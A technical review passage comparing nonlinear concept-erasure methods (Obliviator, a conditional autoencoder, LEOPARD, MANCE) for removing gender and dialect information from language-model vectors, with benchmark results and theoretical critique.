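They tested this on BERT vectors of the biographies by training a single encoder, with either one or four hidden layers, on the same loss. Accuracy on both gender and occupation fell at first, then levelled off and fluctuated before gender accuracy reached chance. The test left out both the repeated rounds and the eigenvalue step, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

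The four-layer encoder also exposed a weakness in testing with neural networks alone. Neural-network probes predicted gender from its output only at chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel reached about 80%. After the eigenvalue step reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks reached about 80% too. The encoder's output therefore still contained gender information, but in a form that the neural networks had failed to learn.

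For this reason, Akbari and colleagues report the highest accuracy among ten probes in their main experiments. Three are neural networks with two hidden layers, trained from different starting points, and seven are support vector machines with different settings. They also tried a network with five hidden layers and several random forests, but these found less leakage than the original ten.

### Leakage falls to about chance, at a cost to the task

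Plotting task accuracy against leakage after every round gives a utility-erasure curve, which shows how much accuracy remains at each level of leakage, not only at the level where the method stopped.

Obliviator reduced leakage to about the majority rate on the biographies and on both DIAL tasks. None of the earlier methods in the comparison did, and their remaining leakage was substantial:

| Data and task | Best earlier method, fine-tuned BERT | Best earlier method, frozen BERT |
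|---|---|---|
| DIAL, mention | 12 points above chance | 12 points above chance |
| DIAL, sentiment | 13 points above chance | 9 points above chance |
| Biographies, occupation | 14 points above chance | 8 points above chance |

The fine-tuned column compares supervised methods, and the frozen column compares unsupervised ones. Obliviator also kept higher task accuracy than the other methods at every level of leakage those methods reached.

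Using the task labels helped most on DIAL. Supervised Obliviator removed "race" with little loss of accuracy on either task, while the unsupervised version lost noticeably more accuracy on frozen vectors. Fine-tuning BERT on the mention task before erasure also preserved accuracy well, even when the erasure didn't use the labels. Akbari and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes task information a larger part of X, so the terms that preserve X also preserve that information.

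The labels made less difference at first on frozen vectors of the biographies, probably because a task with 28 occupations accounts for more of the variation in X than a yes-or-no task does. The gap between the supervised and unsupervised versions widened as erasure continued, because the unsupervised version could not directly protect the remaining occupation information.

Full erasure greatly reduced occupation accuracy on this dataset. Simai and colleagues re-ran Obliviator on frozen BERT vectors, where always guessing the majority gender gives 53.7% accuracy. Occupation accuracy was roughly 80% before erasure. When gender accuracy was down to about 56%, occupation accuracy was about 56% for the unsupervised version and 61% for the supervised one.

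The link between gender and occupation in the data explains only part of such losses. Zhao and Gordon's limit extends to tasks with many classes. If predictions are independent of gender, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the total variation distance between their occupation distributions. That distance is about 0.21, half the demographic parity figure of 0.42 that FaRM's experiments found for a nearly perfect classifier. An occupation classifier on fully erased vectors therefore can't exceed about 90% accuracy on data with the same balance. This limit forces some loss for fine-tuned BERT, which starts near 100%, but it doesn't explain a fall from 80% to 61%.

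Removing the last few points of leakage took most of the computing time. On one GPU, the unsupervised version took 483 seconds to reduce gender-prediction accuracy on frozen BERT vectors from 99.4% to chance, and 324 of those seconds were spent going from 60% to chance. On fine-tuned vectors, the process took 73 minutes, 97% of it spent going from 63% to chance. Because occupation reveals something about gender, this final stage has to remove occupation information as well.

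FaRM took 6 to 9 minutes and KRaM 38 to 55 minutes on frozen vectors of the biographies, and neither reached chance. Both used less than 0.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 8.2 for Obliviator. Simai and colleagues measured about 100 seconds per round for the unsupervised version on a newer processor, or 25 minutes for 15 rounds, so running time depends a good deal on the set-up.

### GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek

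Akbari and colleagues repeated the occupation experiment with frozen vectors from three other language models. They expected more capable models to separate gender from occupation better, so erasing gender should remove less information about occupation.

GPT-2's curve was much like BERT's. With Llama-3.2-1B, Obliviator kept more occupation accuracy in both versions. The clearest improvement came from supervised erasure on DeepSeek-LLM-7B, where occupation accuracy had fallen only slightly when gender prediction reached chance. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and isn't necessarily inherent in the world. The 90% limit is consistent with this, since a classifier on DeepSeek's original vectors reaches only about 85%.

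The re-runs by Simai and colleagues give rough figures. Each range below covers the unsupervised and supervised versions.

| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 50–70% |
| Llama | 63% | 66–74% |

Llama's figures come from a point with more leakage, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. The upper figure for DeepSeek supports the idea that erasure loses less with better vectors, though 70% is a larger loss than Akbari and colleagues describe. If the lower figure belongs to the unsupervised version, that version did worse on DeepSeek than on BERT, whereas Akbari and colleagues found an improvement.

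FaRM and KRaM were much less consistent across models. Both lost almost all occupation accuracy on GPT-2. On Llama, FaRM performed about as it did on BERT, while KRaM improved but still left gender partly predictable. On DeepSeek, KRaM hid gender better than on Llama but lost more occupation accuracy. FaRM kept more of that accuracy but hid gender no better. FaRM's results depend on the depth of its network, so different settings for each model might have helped.

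### Skewed samples

Unsupervised erasure lowers task accuracy more when the concept and the task are correlated in the training data. Akbari and colleagues tested this on the skewed DIAL tweets with DeepMoji vectors. The table shows sentiment accuracy before erasure and after Obliviator reduced "race" accuracy to three levels.

| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Before erasure | "Race" accuracy at 75% | At 65% | At 55% |
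|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Near-complete erasure lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point on balanced data and by almost 15 points on the most skewed version. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to a biased estimate of HSIC, because a skewed sample doesn't reflect how the two variables are related in the wider population. But the dependence is real within the sample, where a happy tweet is evidence about "race". A method without access to the sentiment labels can therefore reduce the dependence by removing sentiment. The correlation alone doesn't explain accuracy as low as 57.8%, since 70% would be possible after perfect erasure even on test data with the same skew.

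### Fairer predictions, with a possible remaining leak

Erasure also made task classifiers treat the groups more equally. On the DIAL mention task, the two groups' rates of each prediction differed by 0.219 on average before erasure and by 0.006 afterwards. The typical gap between the groups' recall for each label fell from 0.211 to 0.042. On the biographies, the recall gap fell from 0.157 to 0.046 with BERT and from 0.152 to 0.066 with DeepSeek. Independence from C doesn't require the recall gap to reach zero.

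One result on the biographies fits poorly with complete erasure. With BERT, the average difference between women and men in how often the classifier predicted an occupation fell only from 0.0204 to 0.0147. If this average weights all 28 occupations equally, the differences still add up to about 0.41 after erasure, so someone who saw only the predicted occupation could guess gender with about 60% accuracy among equal numbers of women and men. Either these figures come from a stage before leakage reached chance, or the probes missed gender information that the occupation classifier used.

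### How far the guarantee reaches

If the population HSIC between a representation and a concept is zero under characteristic kernels, no probe can recover the concept from the representation. Obliviator's training doesn't establish that the population HSIC is zero, and Akbari and colleagues describe a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

The encoder's loss generally isn't lowest where Z and C are independent. HSIC can't go below zero, so its gradient is zero there, but the terms that preserve X and Y usually still have a nonzero gradient. A small step that increases those terms will therefore lower the loss, even if it adds a little information about C to Z.

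A representation can also contain much information about the concept even when HSIC is small. For example, if twelve equally common vectors are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and the class alternates from each to the next, a nonlinear probe can learn the class perfectly. Yet with a Gaussian kernel and γ = 1, HSIC is only about 0.0002, which is less than the average estimate of about 0.0003 from a sample of 1,000 examples with randomly shuffled labels. A narrower kernel, with γ = 10, raises HSIC for the alternating classes to about 0.036.

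A narrower kernel also picks up accidental patterns, so narrowing it indefinitely isn't a solution. In the extreme case, each example resembles only itself, and the estimate for balanced classes is 1/(2n) whatever the labels are, so it gives the encoder no information about C. Obliviator sets the width by the median heuristic, which matches it to the typical distance between examples. Akbari and colleagues found that narrower kernels erased more aggressively, but the curves changed little over a broad range of widths.

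Simai and colleagues show that the encoder could also lower HSIC without removing any information, by shrinking all its outputs towards one point so that every pair has high kernel similarity. Obliviator prevents this by normalising each vector.

To avoid computing a full Gram matrix, Obliviator replaces the Gaussian kernel with random Fourier features, which are cosines of randomly weighted sums of the coordinates. Their products approximate the kernel. Obliviator uses 2,500 or 6,000 features in the first round and 1,500 in later rounds. No finite set of features is characteristic for continuous vectors, because two different distributions can have the same average for every feature in the set. Simai and colleagues found that random features worked about as well as exact kernels in their method, but they used 16,384 of them.

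The HSIC estimate converges to the population value when the function from X to Z is fixed, but Obliviator chooses that function to make the estimate small on its training data. Some of the apparent independence may therefore not carry over to new data.

The best evidence that Obliviator brings dependence close to zero is that a neural network with five hidden layers eventually scored near chance even on its own training examples. A network that flexible would normally memorise many of them, so the erased vectors of women and men must overlap closely. But a weak dependence can remain even when probes score near chance. Simai and colleagues used HSIC to test vectors from their own method, which also trains with an HSIC penalty. On the DIAL mention task, they found no significant dependence in any of 20 held-out samples of 1,000 tweets, but found it in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000.

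Obliviator does worse in tests that limit the damage to other information. Avitan and colleagues applied it to vectors from 13 language models, with three concepts and 7,200 training examples for each combination. They chose the round with the least leakage among those that lowered accuracy on a second attribute by at most one point. On average, probes still predicted the concept 4.3 points better than the majority rate. Allowing a loss of ten points reduced this to 2.7. For gender, with occupation as the second attribute, Obliviator didn't reduce probe accuracy to chance on any of the 13 models when the limit was one or five points.

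## A conditional autoencoder: reconstruction plus independence

Obliviator's loss rewards Z for depending on X and penalises it for depending on C. These aims conflict because X contains information about C. Simai and colleagues instead measure preservation by how well X can be reconstructed from Z and C together. Storing the concept in Z then doesn't improve the reconstruction, because C already provides it.

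Their model is a conditional autoencoder. An encoder e turns X into Z = e(X), and a decoder D turns Z and the concept label back into an estimate of X. The two networks train together, without task labels, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - D(Z, C)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, C),$$

where λ sets the weight of erasure. Each network has two layers, and Z has 512 coordinates.

In the small dataset from the section on linear projections, $x_1$ and C are each independently +1 or −1, and $x_2 = x_1 + C$. An encoder that returns $x_1$ brings the loss to zero, because the decoder also receives C and can output $(z, z + c)$. Without C as an input to the decoder, as in an ordinary autoencoder, Z would have to store C to rebuild $x_2$.

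Both ingredients appeared in earlier work. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Lopez, Regier and colleagues, 2018) combined an HSIC penalty with a decoder that receives the unwanted variable. *Discovery of Single Independent Latent Variable* (Shaham, Katz and colleagues, 2021) used an adversary instead of HSIC, for instance to extract a fetus's heartbeat from a recording that also contains the mother's. It also proved an early version of the theorem below. Simai and colleagues turn that result into a statement about concept erasure and test the method on language-model vectors.

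### Why rebuilding X preserves information

By the chain rule from the section on perfect erasure functions, a Z independent of C keeps H(X|C) − H(X|Z,C) bits of information about X. The encoder can't change the first term, so it has to minimise the second, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z and C are known. This uncertainty is zero if a decoder can rebuild X perfectly from Z and C.

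Theorem 1 adds a model of where X comes from. It assumes that X = f(U, C), where U is a hidden variable independent of C and f never maps two different pairs (u, c) to the same vector. If reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of C, then

$$I(X;Z) = H(X \mid C) = H(U).$$

The first equality holds because perfect reconstruction makes H(X|Z,C) zero. The second holds because U and X determine each other within each concept class, so H(X|C) = H(U|C), and this equals H(U) because U is independent of C. No other function of X that is independent of C can keep more information about X.

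The theorem covers discrete variables, while language-model vectors are continuous. Simai and colleagues expect a continuous version to need more advanced mathematics but to use the same idea.

If the model holds and the networks are flexible enough, both terms of the loss can be zero at once, so independence is compatible with the lowest possible loss for any λ. This is an advantage over Obliviator's loss, which can usually go lower if the representation retains a little information about the concept.

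A loss of zero doesn't guarantee that Z is useful, for the same reason that a perfect erasure function can pair the wrong points. In the small dataset, an encoder could return the product $x_1C$ instead of $x_1$. This product is also independent of C, and the decoder can recover $x_1$ by multiplying it by C, so the loss is again zero. But if the task label Y is $x_1$, a classifier that sees only $x_1C$ does no better than chance. In practice, the encoder may well learn $x_1$ rather than $x_1C$, since $x_1$ is a simpler function of the input, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

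### When reconstruction is imperfect

A small error in rebuilding X could still hide a large error in U, if very different values of U produced almost the same vector. To rule this out, Simai and colleagues assume that a function h recovers U from X and C, so that h(f(u, c), c) = u, and that h is Lipschitz:

$$\lVert h(x, c) - h(x', c)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

A small change in x can then change the recovered u by at most L times as much. Applying h to the decoder's output gives an estimate $\hat{U} = h(D(Z,C), C)$, which satisfies

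$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert U - \hat{U}\rVert^2 \le L^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - D(Z,C)\rVert^2.$$

If U takes finitely many values that are at least Δ apart, one can round $\hat U$ to the nearest of them. Rounding gives the wrong value only if $\hat U$ is off by at least Δ/2. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most $4L^2\varepsilon/\Delta^2$, where ε is the average squared reconstruction error. In the small dataset, L = 1 and Δ = 2, so an ε of 0.05 means at most 5% of the rounded values are wrong. By Fano's inequality, someone who knows C can then get at least 0.71 of the 1 bit in U from Z.

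This bound covers only preservation. An encoder that copied X would have an ε of zero and leak the concept completely. The paper gives no corresponding bound on leakage when HSIC is small but nonzero. L is also unknown for real language-model vectors.

### The case against HSIC as a measure of preservation

Simai and colleagues use HSIC to remove the concept but object to Obliviator's use of it to preserve X. With characteristic kernels, HSIC and mutual information are both zero only under independence, but when variables are dependent, a higher HSIC doesn't always mean higher mutual information.

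The paper's counterexample shrinks all outputs towards one point, as in the previous section, which lowers HSIC but loses no information. If two pairs of variables have different mutual information, shrinking each Z by a suitable amount gives both pairs the same HSIC, so HSIC can't determine how much information Z holds.

Obliviator's normalisation blocks this rescaling. Akbari and colleagues chose the normalisation to stop the encoder from inflating HSIC by enlarging its outputs. But maximising HSIC can still discard information when output lengths are fixed. Suppose X is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, which is 2 bits, and every output must have length 1. With linear kernels, HSIC(Z,X) is largest when all positive values of X share one output and all negative values share the opposite one, which loses one of the two bits.

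Mutual information, however, ignores geometry, which was also a weakness of perfect erasure functions. *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (Li, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021) describes an encoder that maps one input to random even numbers and another to random odd numbers, so the two alternate along a line. The output holds as much information about the input as an output of just 0 or 1 would, but it would be much harder for a later classifier to use.

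Sensitivity to geometry can therefore help. Mutual information is the same for both encoders in the small dataset, but HSIC(Z,X) with linear kernels is 2 when Z is $x_1$ and 0 when Z is $x_1C$, so it favours the output that a classifier can use.

The autoencoder minimises squared error rather than maximising mutual information directly. Squared error also depends on geometry and gives more weight to directions in which X varies a lot. The method's clearest advantages are that the decoder receives C separately and that, with zero error, the code keeps everything about X that C can't supply.

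### More profession accuracy at the same leakage

On Bias in Bios, the autoencoder kept much more information about people's professions than Obliviator did at the same level of gender leakage. The table gives approximate accuracies on frozen vectors. Always guessing the majority gender gives 53.7%.

| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, autoencoder |
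|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56% unsupervised, 61% supervised | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

The BERT result suggests that much of Obliviator's loss was avoidable. The Llama comparison is weaker evidence about complete erasure, because gender accuracy was still about nine points above the majority rate.

More training or a larger λ moves the autoencoder along the same trade-off. With λ = 5 on BERT vectors, gender accuracy fell from 60.4% after 200 passes through the data to 54.7% after 500. Profession accuracy, which was 80.5% before erasure, was 76.3% after 200 passes and 72.3% after 500.

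On the two DIAL tasks, where the concept is "race", the autoencoder clearly beat unsupervised Obliviator. It matched supervised Obliviator on mention detection and did better on sentiment when leakage was low, although it never saw the task labels. Its sentiment predictions were also fairer for a given accuracy. When the rate of each prediction differed by about 0.03 between the two groups, the autoencoder's accuracy was roughly 69%, compared with 60% for unsupervised Obliviator and 67% for supervised.

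The advantage may be smaller when others use the method. Simai and colleagues trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off between task accuracy and leakage. They did this for every method, but the absolute figures are still optimistic. Akbari and colleagues reported the worst of their runs and still found a smaller loss for supervised Obliviator on DeepSeek, so the re-run may understate how well that method can perform.

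Obliviator also may not be the strongest competitor. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports 68.5% profession accuracy at 56.8% gender accuracy for its method, LEOPARD, which doesn't use task labels either. The two papers' probes may differ, but 68.5% is much closer to the autoencoder's 74% than Obliviator's 56% is.

The experiments also don't confirm Simai and colleagues' suggestion that the reconstruction term is responsible for the improvement. Obliviator differs in other ways too, since it works in repeated rounds and reduces the number of coordinates along the way.

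The autoencoder trains faster than unsupervised Obliviator. On BERT vectors of the biographies, 500 passes took about 9 minutes, compared with 25 minutes for Obliviator on the same type of processor.

### Gender and profession are correlated

Theorem 1 requires the hidden variable U to be independent of C, but profession is correlated with gender in the biographies. Anything computed from U alone is independent of gender, so U can't determine profession. Therefore, even if training reached the theorem's optimum, Z might not preserve all the information about profession.

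A U that meets the assumption often exists, but it may not be what a user wants to keep. Suppose each vector contains a person's height and gender. The person's height percentile among people of the same gender is independent of gender, and together with gender it determines the height. An encoder that returns this percentile satisfies the theorem, but a task that depends on height in centimetres would lose accuracy.

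Simai and colleagues used synthetic data to test what happens when the assumption fails. U had three independent, normally distributed coordinates, and C had four equally common classes. They set C from a mix of the first coordinate and random noise, and increased the coordinate's share, α, from 0 to 1. At α = 1, the first coordinate alone determined the class.

A probe's accuracy at predicting C from Z stayed near the chance level of 25% throughout. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable, while information about the first declined gradually, with most of it remaining up to α = 0.5. This is encouraging because the method removed mainly the content that overlapped with the concept. But the simulation confined that overlap to one of three coordinates and used a λ of 50, ten times the value selected for the real datasets. Gender and profession may be much harder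 to separate in a language model's vectors.

### The trained vectors still depend on the concept

The theorem describes an optimum that training may not reach. In theory, when an autoencoder's decoder receives the unwanted variable, the best encoder's output is independent of that variable. But *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) reports that the outputs of trained encoders were often significantly correlated with it.

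Simai and colleagues checked their own vectors with three further types of probe. Each cell shows how accurately a probe predicted the concept.

| Probe | Biographies, gender | DIAL mention, "race" | DIAL sentiment, "race" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network, four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Gaussian-kernel classifier | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

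The main results use a five-layer neural-network probe and may understate leakage on the mention task. A classifier that looks up the most similar training examples detected seven points of leakage on that task, more than twice as much as the neural network.

The HSIC test from the previous section gives more direct evidence. It compares the HSIC between Z and C on held-out tweets with the values after each of 500 random shuffles of the concept labels. At the 5% level, about one sample in 20 would appear dependent by chance even if Z and C were independent. On the sentiment task, the test detected dependence in none of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets but in 10 of 20 samples of 5,000, much the same result as on the mention task.

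The autoencoder reduced HSIC at least 84-fold on the mention task and 67-fold on the sentiment task, so the remaining dependence is weak. But Z still fails the theorem's independence condition on both tasks, because the dependence is not zero.

One steering result also raises doubts about the probes. Simai and colleagues encoded the biographies' BERT vectors, decoded them all with the same gender value, and trained a new profession probe on the outputs. It reached 80.0% accuracy, almost the same as on the original vectors. These outputs depend on a biography only through Z, so Z must contain enough information to predict profession with 80% accuracy. Yet probes trained directly on Z in the erasure experiments reached only about 72% to 75% near full erasure. Perhaps the steering model erased less, in which case it may also have left more gender information in Z. Otherwise the probes on Z missed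 profession information that the decoder made easier to read, and they could have missed gender information in the same way.

### Giving the decoder a different concept value

The decoder can also change a concept instead of removing it, which is known as steering. Given Z and a new concept value c′, it outputs a version of the vector with that value. Simai and colleagues prove that steering is exact under the conditions of Theorem 1 if, in addition, no relabelling of the values of U leaves its distribution unchanged. The small dataset shows why the extra condition is needed, because with Z = $x_1C$, switching C would also flip $x_1$. To make the language model Qwen2.5-7B less toxic, they steered its final-layer vectors at every generated word. Replacing each vector with the decoder's output ruined the text because reconstruction errors built up. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the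 text is, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. They instead kept the original vector and added only the difference between the decoder's outputs for "non-toxic" and "toxic". Average toxicity then fell from 0.163 to 0.074, with a perplexity of 3.81. MiMiC, a linear method that matches the mean and covariance of the non-toxic vectors, reached 0.078 with a perplexity of 3.94 and stayed equally close to the topic of the prompt. With stronger steering, the autoencoder's toxicity was slightly higher than MiMiC's (0.037 compared with 0.034), but its perplexity was lower (4.77 compared with 5.28). The erasure guarantee doesn't cover this version of steering, because the result still includes the original vector and whatever it reveals about the concept.

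## LEOPARD and MANCE: nonlinear erasure that stays close to the original vectors

A network trained to erase a concept can map vectors into a different space. A new classifier can learn to use the output, but the language model that produced the original vectors can't, because its later layers were trained on activations of a certain size and arrangement. Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder both have this problem, although the autoencoder's decoder can map vectors back to the original space with some error.

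LEOPARD and MANCE edit the vectors within the original space. LEOPARD applies an orthogonal projection, while MANCE moves each vector in small steps intended to keep it in the region where the model's own vectors lie.

### Why the right number of coordinates isn't enough

When researchers erase a concept from a model's activations to test whether the model uses it, a change in the output is ambiguous. The model may have relied on the concept, or the edit may have produced vectors unlike any the later layers normally receive.

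Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common edits often produce vectors outside the network's natural distribution. For example, if the natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

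Some of these departures are harmless. If W is the next layer's weight matrix and an edit adds a vector δ with Wδ = 0, that layer's output doesn't change. Other departures activate parts of the network that natural vectors never activate. The output may then match the prediction for the wrong reason, or the model may behave differently on untested inputs.

Linear methods vary a lot in this respect. According to *LEACE*, applying INLP to several layers of a transformer turns its output into gibberish, whereas LEACE can edit every layer.

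### LEOPARD: a projection that matches distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger introduced LEOPARD in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. It learns a matrix U with d rows and r orthonormal columns, and outputs Z = PX with $P = UU^\top$. The projection keeps r dimensions and deletes the other d − r. For a two-valued concept, training minimises

$$\eta\,\lVert U^\top U - I\rVert_F^2 + \mathrm{MMD}^2,$$

where the first term keeps the columns of U close to orthonormal and η is its weight. The second term is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the two classes' average kernel features:

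$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bigl\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(Z) \mid C = 0] - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(Z) \mid C = 1] \,\bigr\rVert^2.$$

With more than two classes, LEOPARD adds up the discrepancies between all pairs. For two equally common classes, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is eight times the HSIC that Obliviator minimises. LEOPARD's kernel, a sum of five Gaussians of different widths, is characteristic, so an MMD of zero over the whole population would again mean full independence. The method doesn't guarantee this, because training only makes a sample estimate of the MMD small, and a final step rounds the learned matrix to the nearest true projection.

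A linear map can defeat a nonlinear probe if it gives the classes the same distribution, as projecting the four clusters onto either axis does. LEACE's criterion doesn't distinguish this projection from one onto a diagonal, but LEOPARD's loss does. With a single Gaussian kernel and γ = ½, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is zero on either axis and about 0.77 on the diagonal through (1, 1). Projecting onto an axis keeps one bit of information about which cluster a point came from, the most that any perfect eraser could keep.

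Other data have no such direction. Suppose one class is spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and the other around a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. When the data are projected onto any line through the centre, two-thirds of the second class lands farther from the centre than any of the first. So the only linear map that erases the class sends everything to zero. Dividing each vector by its length would erase the class but keep the angle.

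Before LEOPARD, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) used an orthogonal projection to match two groups' distributions in *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold*. Their method also seeks to retain as much variance as possible. LEOPARD has no variance term, so what it preserves depends on the rank r and on the starting projection, which keeps the first r coordinates. Rewarding retained variance might preserve more at the same rank.

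### A linear step first

LEOPARD often leaves a strong linear signal. A Gaussian kernel can detect a difference between class means, but the loss doesn't prioritize that difference. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore also tested a cascaded version that first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE and then runs LEOPARD on the remaining dimensions.

On BERT vectors of the biographies, with 150 dimensions kept, a neural network predicted gender with 82.1% accuracy after ordinary LEOPARD and 55.9% after the cascaded version. The second step is linear, so the class means stay equal and the vectors keep LEACE's protection against linear probes.

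Batch size also matters because MMD estimates from small samples are noisy. Reducing the batch size from 8,192 biographies to 512 raised gender accuracy at rank 150 from 55.9% to 63.8%.

### Two objections to rate-distortion erasure

Saillenfest and Lemberger object that the nonlinear maps used by FaRM and KRaM may damage information unrelated to the concept. They also object that these methods try to erase information with invertible functions, which only become nearly non-invertible during training. Strictly speaking, an invertible map erases nothing, since anyone who inverted it would recover X and could then predict C.

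The first objection fits the results on word vectors and biographies, where FaRM and KRaM lost a lot of unrelated information. But it doesn't hold in general. In the example of the two circles, the nonlinear map keeps the angle, while the linear one keeps nothing.

The second objection is weaker. A ReLU network sets negative values to zero, so it need not be invertible. A non-invertible map can also leave a concept almost intact. After LEACE, for example, nonlinear probes can still recover the concept almost as well as before. Even LEOPARD's projection would normally keep thousands of distinct word vectors distinct, so someone with a table of the projected words could look up each word's gender label.

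The paper also says that an orthogonal projection preserves the distances between vectors. This is true only for pairs whose difference lies entirely within the kept dimensions. Other pairs move closer together, and in the four-cluster example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) merge.

### Where the projection wins and where it loses

Saillenfest and Lemberger erased gender from GloVe vectors, treating it as a concept with three values: male-biased, female-biased and neutral. They reimplemented FaRM and KRaM for comparison. Guessing gives 50% accuracy for two classes and 33% for three, and random vectors would have an alignment score of about 0.5.

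| Method | Rank | Gender accuracy, two classes | Gender accuracy, three classes | Alignment | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 298 | 96.3% | 81.1% | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| FaRM | 295 | 52.7% | 36.4% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 289 | 53.7% | 36.1% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD | 75 | 57.3% | 39.7% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 125 | 51.8% | 36.3% | 0.76 | 0.64 |

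The cascaded version hid gender about as well as FaRM and KRaM while preserving more neighbours and more of the similarities that people perceive between words. It deleted 175 of 300 dimensions, which again suggests that rank is a poor predictor of utility.

The next table gives results for the biographies and the DIAL tweets. Always guessing the majority class is 53.5% accurate for gender and 50% accurate for "race".

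| Method | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | "Race" accuracy | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 75.7% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, rank 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% | 84.5% | 74.8% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, rank 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% | 80.4% | 74.7% |
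| Cascaded LEOPARD, rank 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% | 67.6% | 71.8% |

On the biographies, LEOPARD at rank 150 kept occupation accuracy 14 points higher than KRaM did, with about the same leakage. Reducing the rank to 50 cut leakage by another two points but lowered occupation accuracy by 11 points.

On DIAL, LEOPARD did worse than both networks. Even when it kept only 15 of 300 dimensions, a probe predicted "race" with 57.2% accuracy, and sentiment accuracy had fallen to 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of linear maps when a concept is encoded nonlinearly.

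They also report the length of the code for the concept labels given the erased vectors, and treat a longer code as better erasure. By this measure FaRM beats LEOPARD on the biographies, with 237 kilobits against 192 at rank 150. But they computed these figures on 100,000 biographies, whose binary labels fit into 100 kilobits without the vectors. Both codes are longer than they would be without a probe, so the difference between them probably reflects overfitting more than erasure.

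LEOPARD made occupation predictions fairer. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised an occupation correlated with the share of women in that occupation. This correlation fell from 0.84 on the original vectors to 0.13 with LEOPARD at rank 250.

### MANCE: small steps among natural vectors

Avitan and colleagues base MANCE on the idea that a model's vectors lie on a manifold, a thin, curved region of the space. They hypothesise that edits along this manifold damage other concepts less than equally effective edits in arbitrary directions. In the sycophancy data, they estimated that the vectors vary locally in only 34 to 53 dimensions, although the full spaces have hundreds or thousands.

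Steering experiments give similar evidence. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), moving a language model's activations in a straight line pushed its next-token predictions far from the intended distribution, while following the curve of the natural activations kept the predictions much closer to it.

MANCE erases a two-valued concept in 60 rounds. It trains a neural-network probe to predict C and retrains it from scratch every eight rounds, since removing one signal can expose another. In each round, it updates every vector x as follows:

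1. It finds the nearest neighbours of x among the original, unedited vectors and subtracts their mean. A singular value decomposition gives the directions $v_1, \dots, v_r$ in which they vary most, with singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_r$. These directions approximate the manifold near x.
2. It computes the gradient of the probe's output with respect to x and scales it to length 1, giving u. It then keeps only the part of u along the local directions and gives more weight to those in which the neighbours vary more:

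$$d = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \sigma_\ell\,(v_\ell^\top u)\,v_\ell, \qquad \hat{u} = \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

3. It moves x along this direction:

$$x \leftarrow x - \lambda\,(x^\top\hat{u})\,\hat{u}, \qquad \lambda = \min\left(64,\ \frac{0.1\,\rho}{\lvert x^\top\hat{u}\rvert}\right),$$

where ρ is the average distance from x to its neighbours.

With λ = 1, the update would remove the component of x along $\hat{u}$, as INLP does with its classifier's direction. A larger λ reverses the component's sign. The formula limits each move to a tenth of ρ, so steps are smaller for vectors in crowded regions than for isolated ones.

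The edited vectors stay only approximately on the manifold. Suppose the natural vectors lie on a circle of radius 1. Every step along a tangent moves the vector slightly outwards, and no later step corrects this. After 60 steps, the vector is about 1.01 from the centre if the neighbours are 0.2 away on average, but roughly 1.3 from it if they are 1 away, because the steps are longer. The edited vectors therefore end up farther from the manifold when the data are sparse or the manifold is strongly curved.

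Two variants of MANCE first apply closed-form erasure. MANCE+ starts with LEACE, and MANCE++ adds CovMatch, which compares the two classes' covariance matrices and deletes the two directions in which they differ most.

### Results over 119 settings

The text experiments are the ones that tested Obliviator on 13 language models, which had 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They used activations from each model's middle layer, and each experiment erased one concept while trying to preserve another, known as the control:

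- gender, with profession as the control;
- the safety of a response, with helpfulness as the control;
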